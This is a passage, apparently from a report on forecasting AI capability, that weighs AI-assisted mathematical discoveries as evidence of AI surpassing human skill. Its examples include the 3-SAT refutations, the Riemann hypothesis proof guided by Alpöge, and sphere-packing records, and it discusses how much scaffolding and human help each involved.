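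A general model did this work inside an elaborate scaffold. Agents shared proofs through a wiki and criticized one another's proposals at scheduled conferences. In the three simulations, an average of 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from the wiki and 24% from conferences. These shares show where the ideas came from, but a single team with the whole budget might have found the same ones. The researchers gave the agents no problem-specific ideas, but they chose the tasks, set up the teams and wrote the formal specifications, which the agents could not go beyond. For example, the enzyme specification ruled out the kind of change behind much of the recent human progress.

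### Algorithms and the Riemann hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, which Shirobokov and colleagues cite as AI-generated. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its result. Because two companies' models solved the problem in the same month, it is less likely that one unusual scaffold was responsible. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Simplifying a known proof is easier than finding one, so the simpler proofs are only weak evidence that people could have refuted the hypothesis earlier.

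OpenAI also published AI-generated algorithms that month for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes them as needing very slightly fewer than n log n steps. In November OpenAI proved that the minimum in the standard linear-circuit model is about n times the square root of log n. It is unclear how much scaffolding or human guidance OpenAI used on either problem. "Most from a single prompt" suggests that there was often little, but any particular result could be an exception.

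Human guidance clearly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guiding Claude to the right version of the problem. Claude then supplied crucial steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof, at 17 million lines of Lean, is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

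Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for over 150 years, so a lack of earlier attempts doesn't explain this result. People had also named the hypothesis in advance as a test for AI, which avoids much of the usual selection problem. The result is the best evidence here of performance beyond what people had managed alone. But it reflects the combined work of a general model, an expert and a proof checker, and there is no comparable run of Claude without Alpöge.

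### Using discoveries in a series of crossings

A discovery can give the latest possible date by which AI, or a team including it, first beat the best human result on that problem. It can also show that AI doesn't stop improving at the human level, which an exam with a maximum score can't show. But it can't show when AI began to cross the human skill range. Counting from AI's first failed attempt measures how long AI took to make the discovery, not how long it took to go from weak to excellent human performance.

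Old records can serve as a rough scale, though they compare periods of history rather than people. In a talk, James Zou, one of EinsteinArena's developers, traced the 11-dimensional bound back to 440 spheres, a record that preceded 582 (AI Engineer, 2026). The $20 runs described earlier stopped just short of 440, although AlphaEvolve had reached 593 with an older Gemini model. How people used the models therefore made more difference on this scale than decades of human progress, and a forecaster who used either result alone to place AI on it would be badly wrong.

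Measuring a human skill range for discovery would require many people to work on the same unsolved problems under the same conditions. AtCoder's long optimization contests come close to this, and results from such contests could be included in a series of crossings. The Riemann proof and the 604 spheres belong in a separate list that records the model, scaffold and human help for each.
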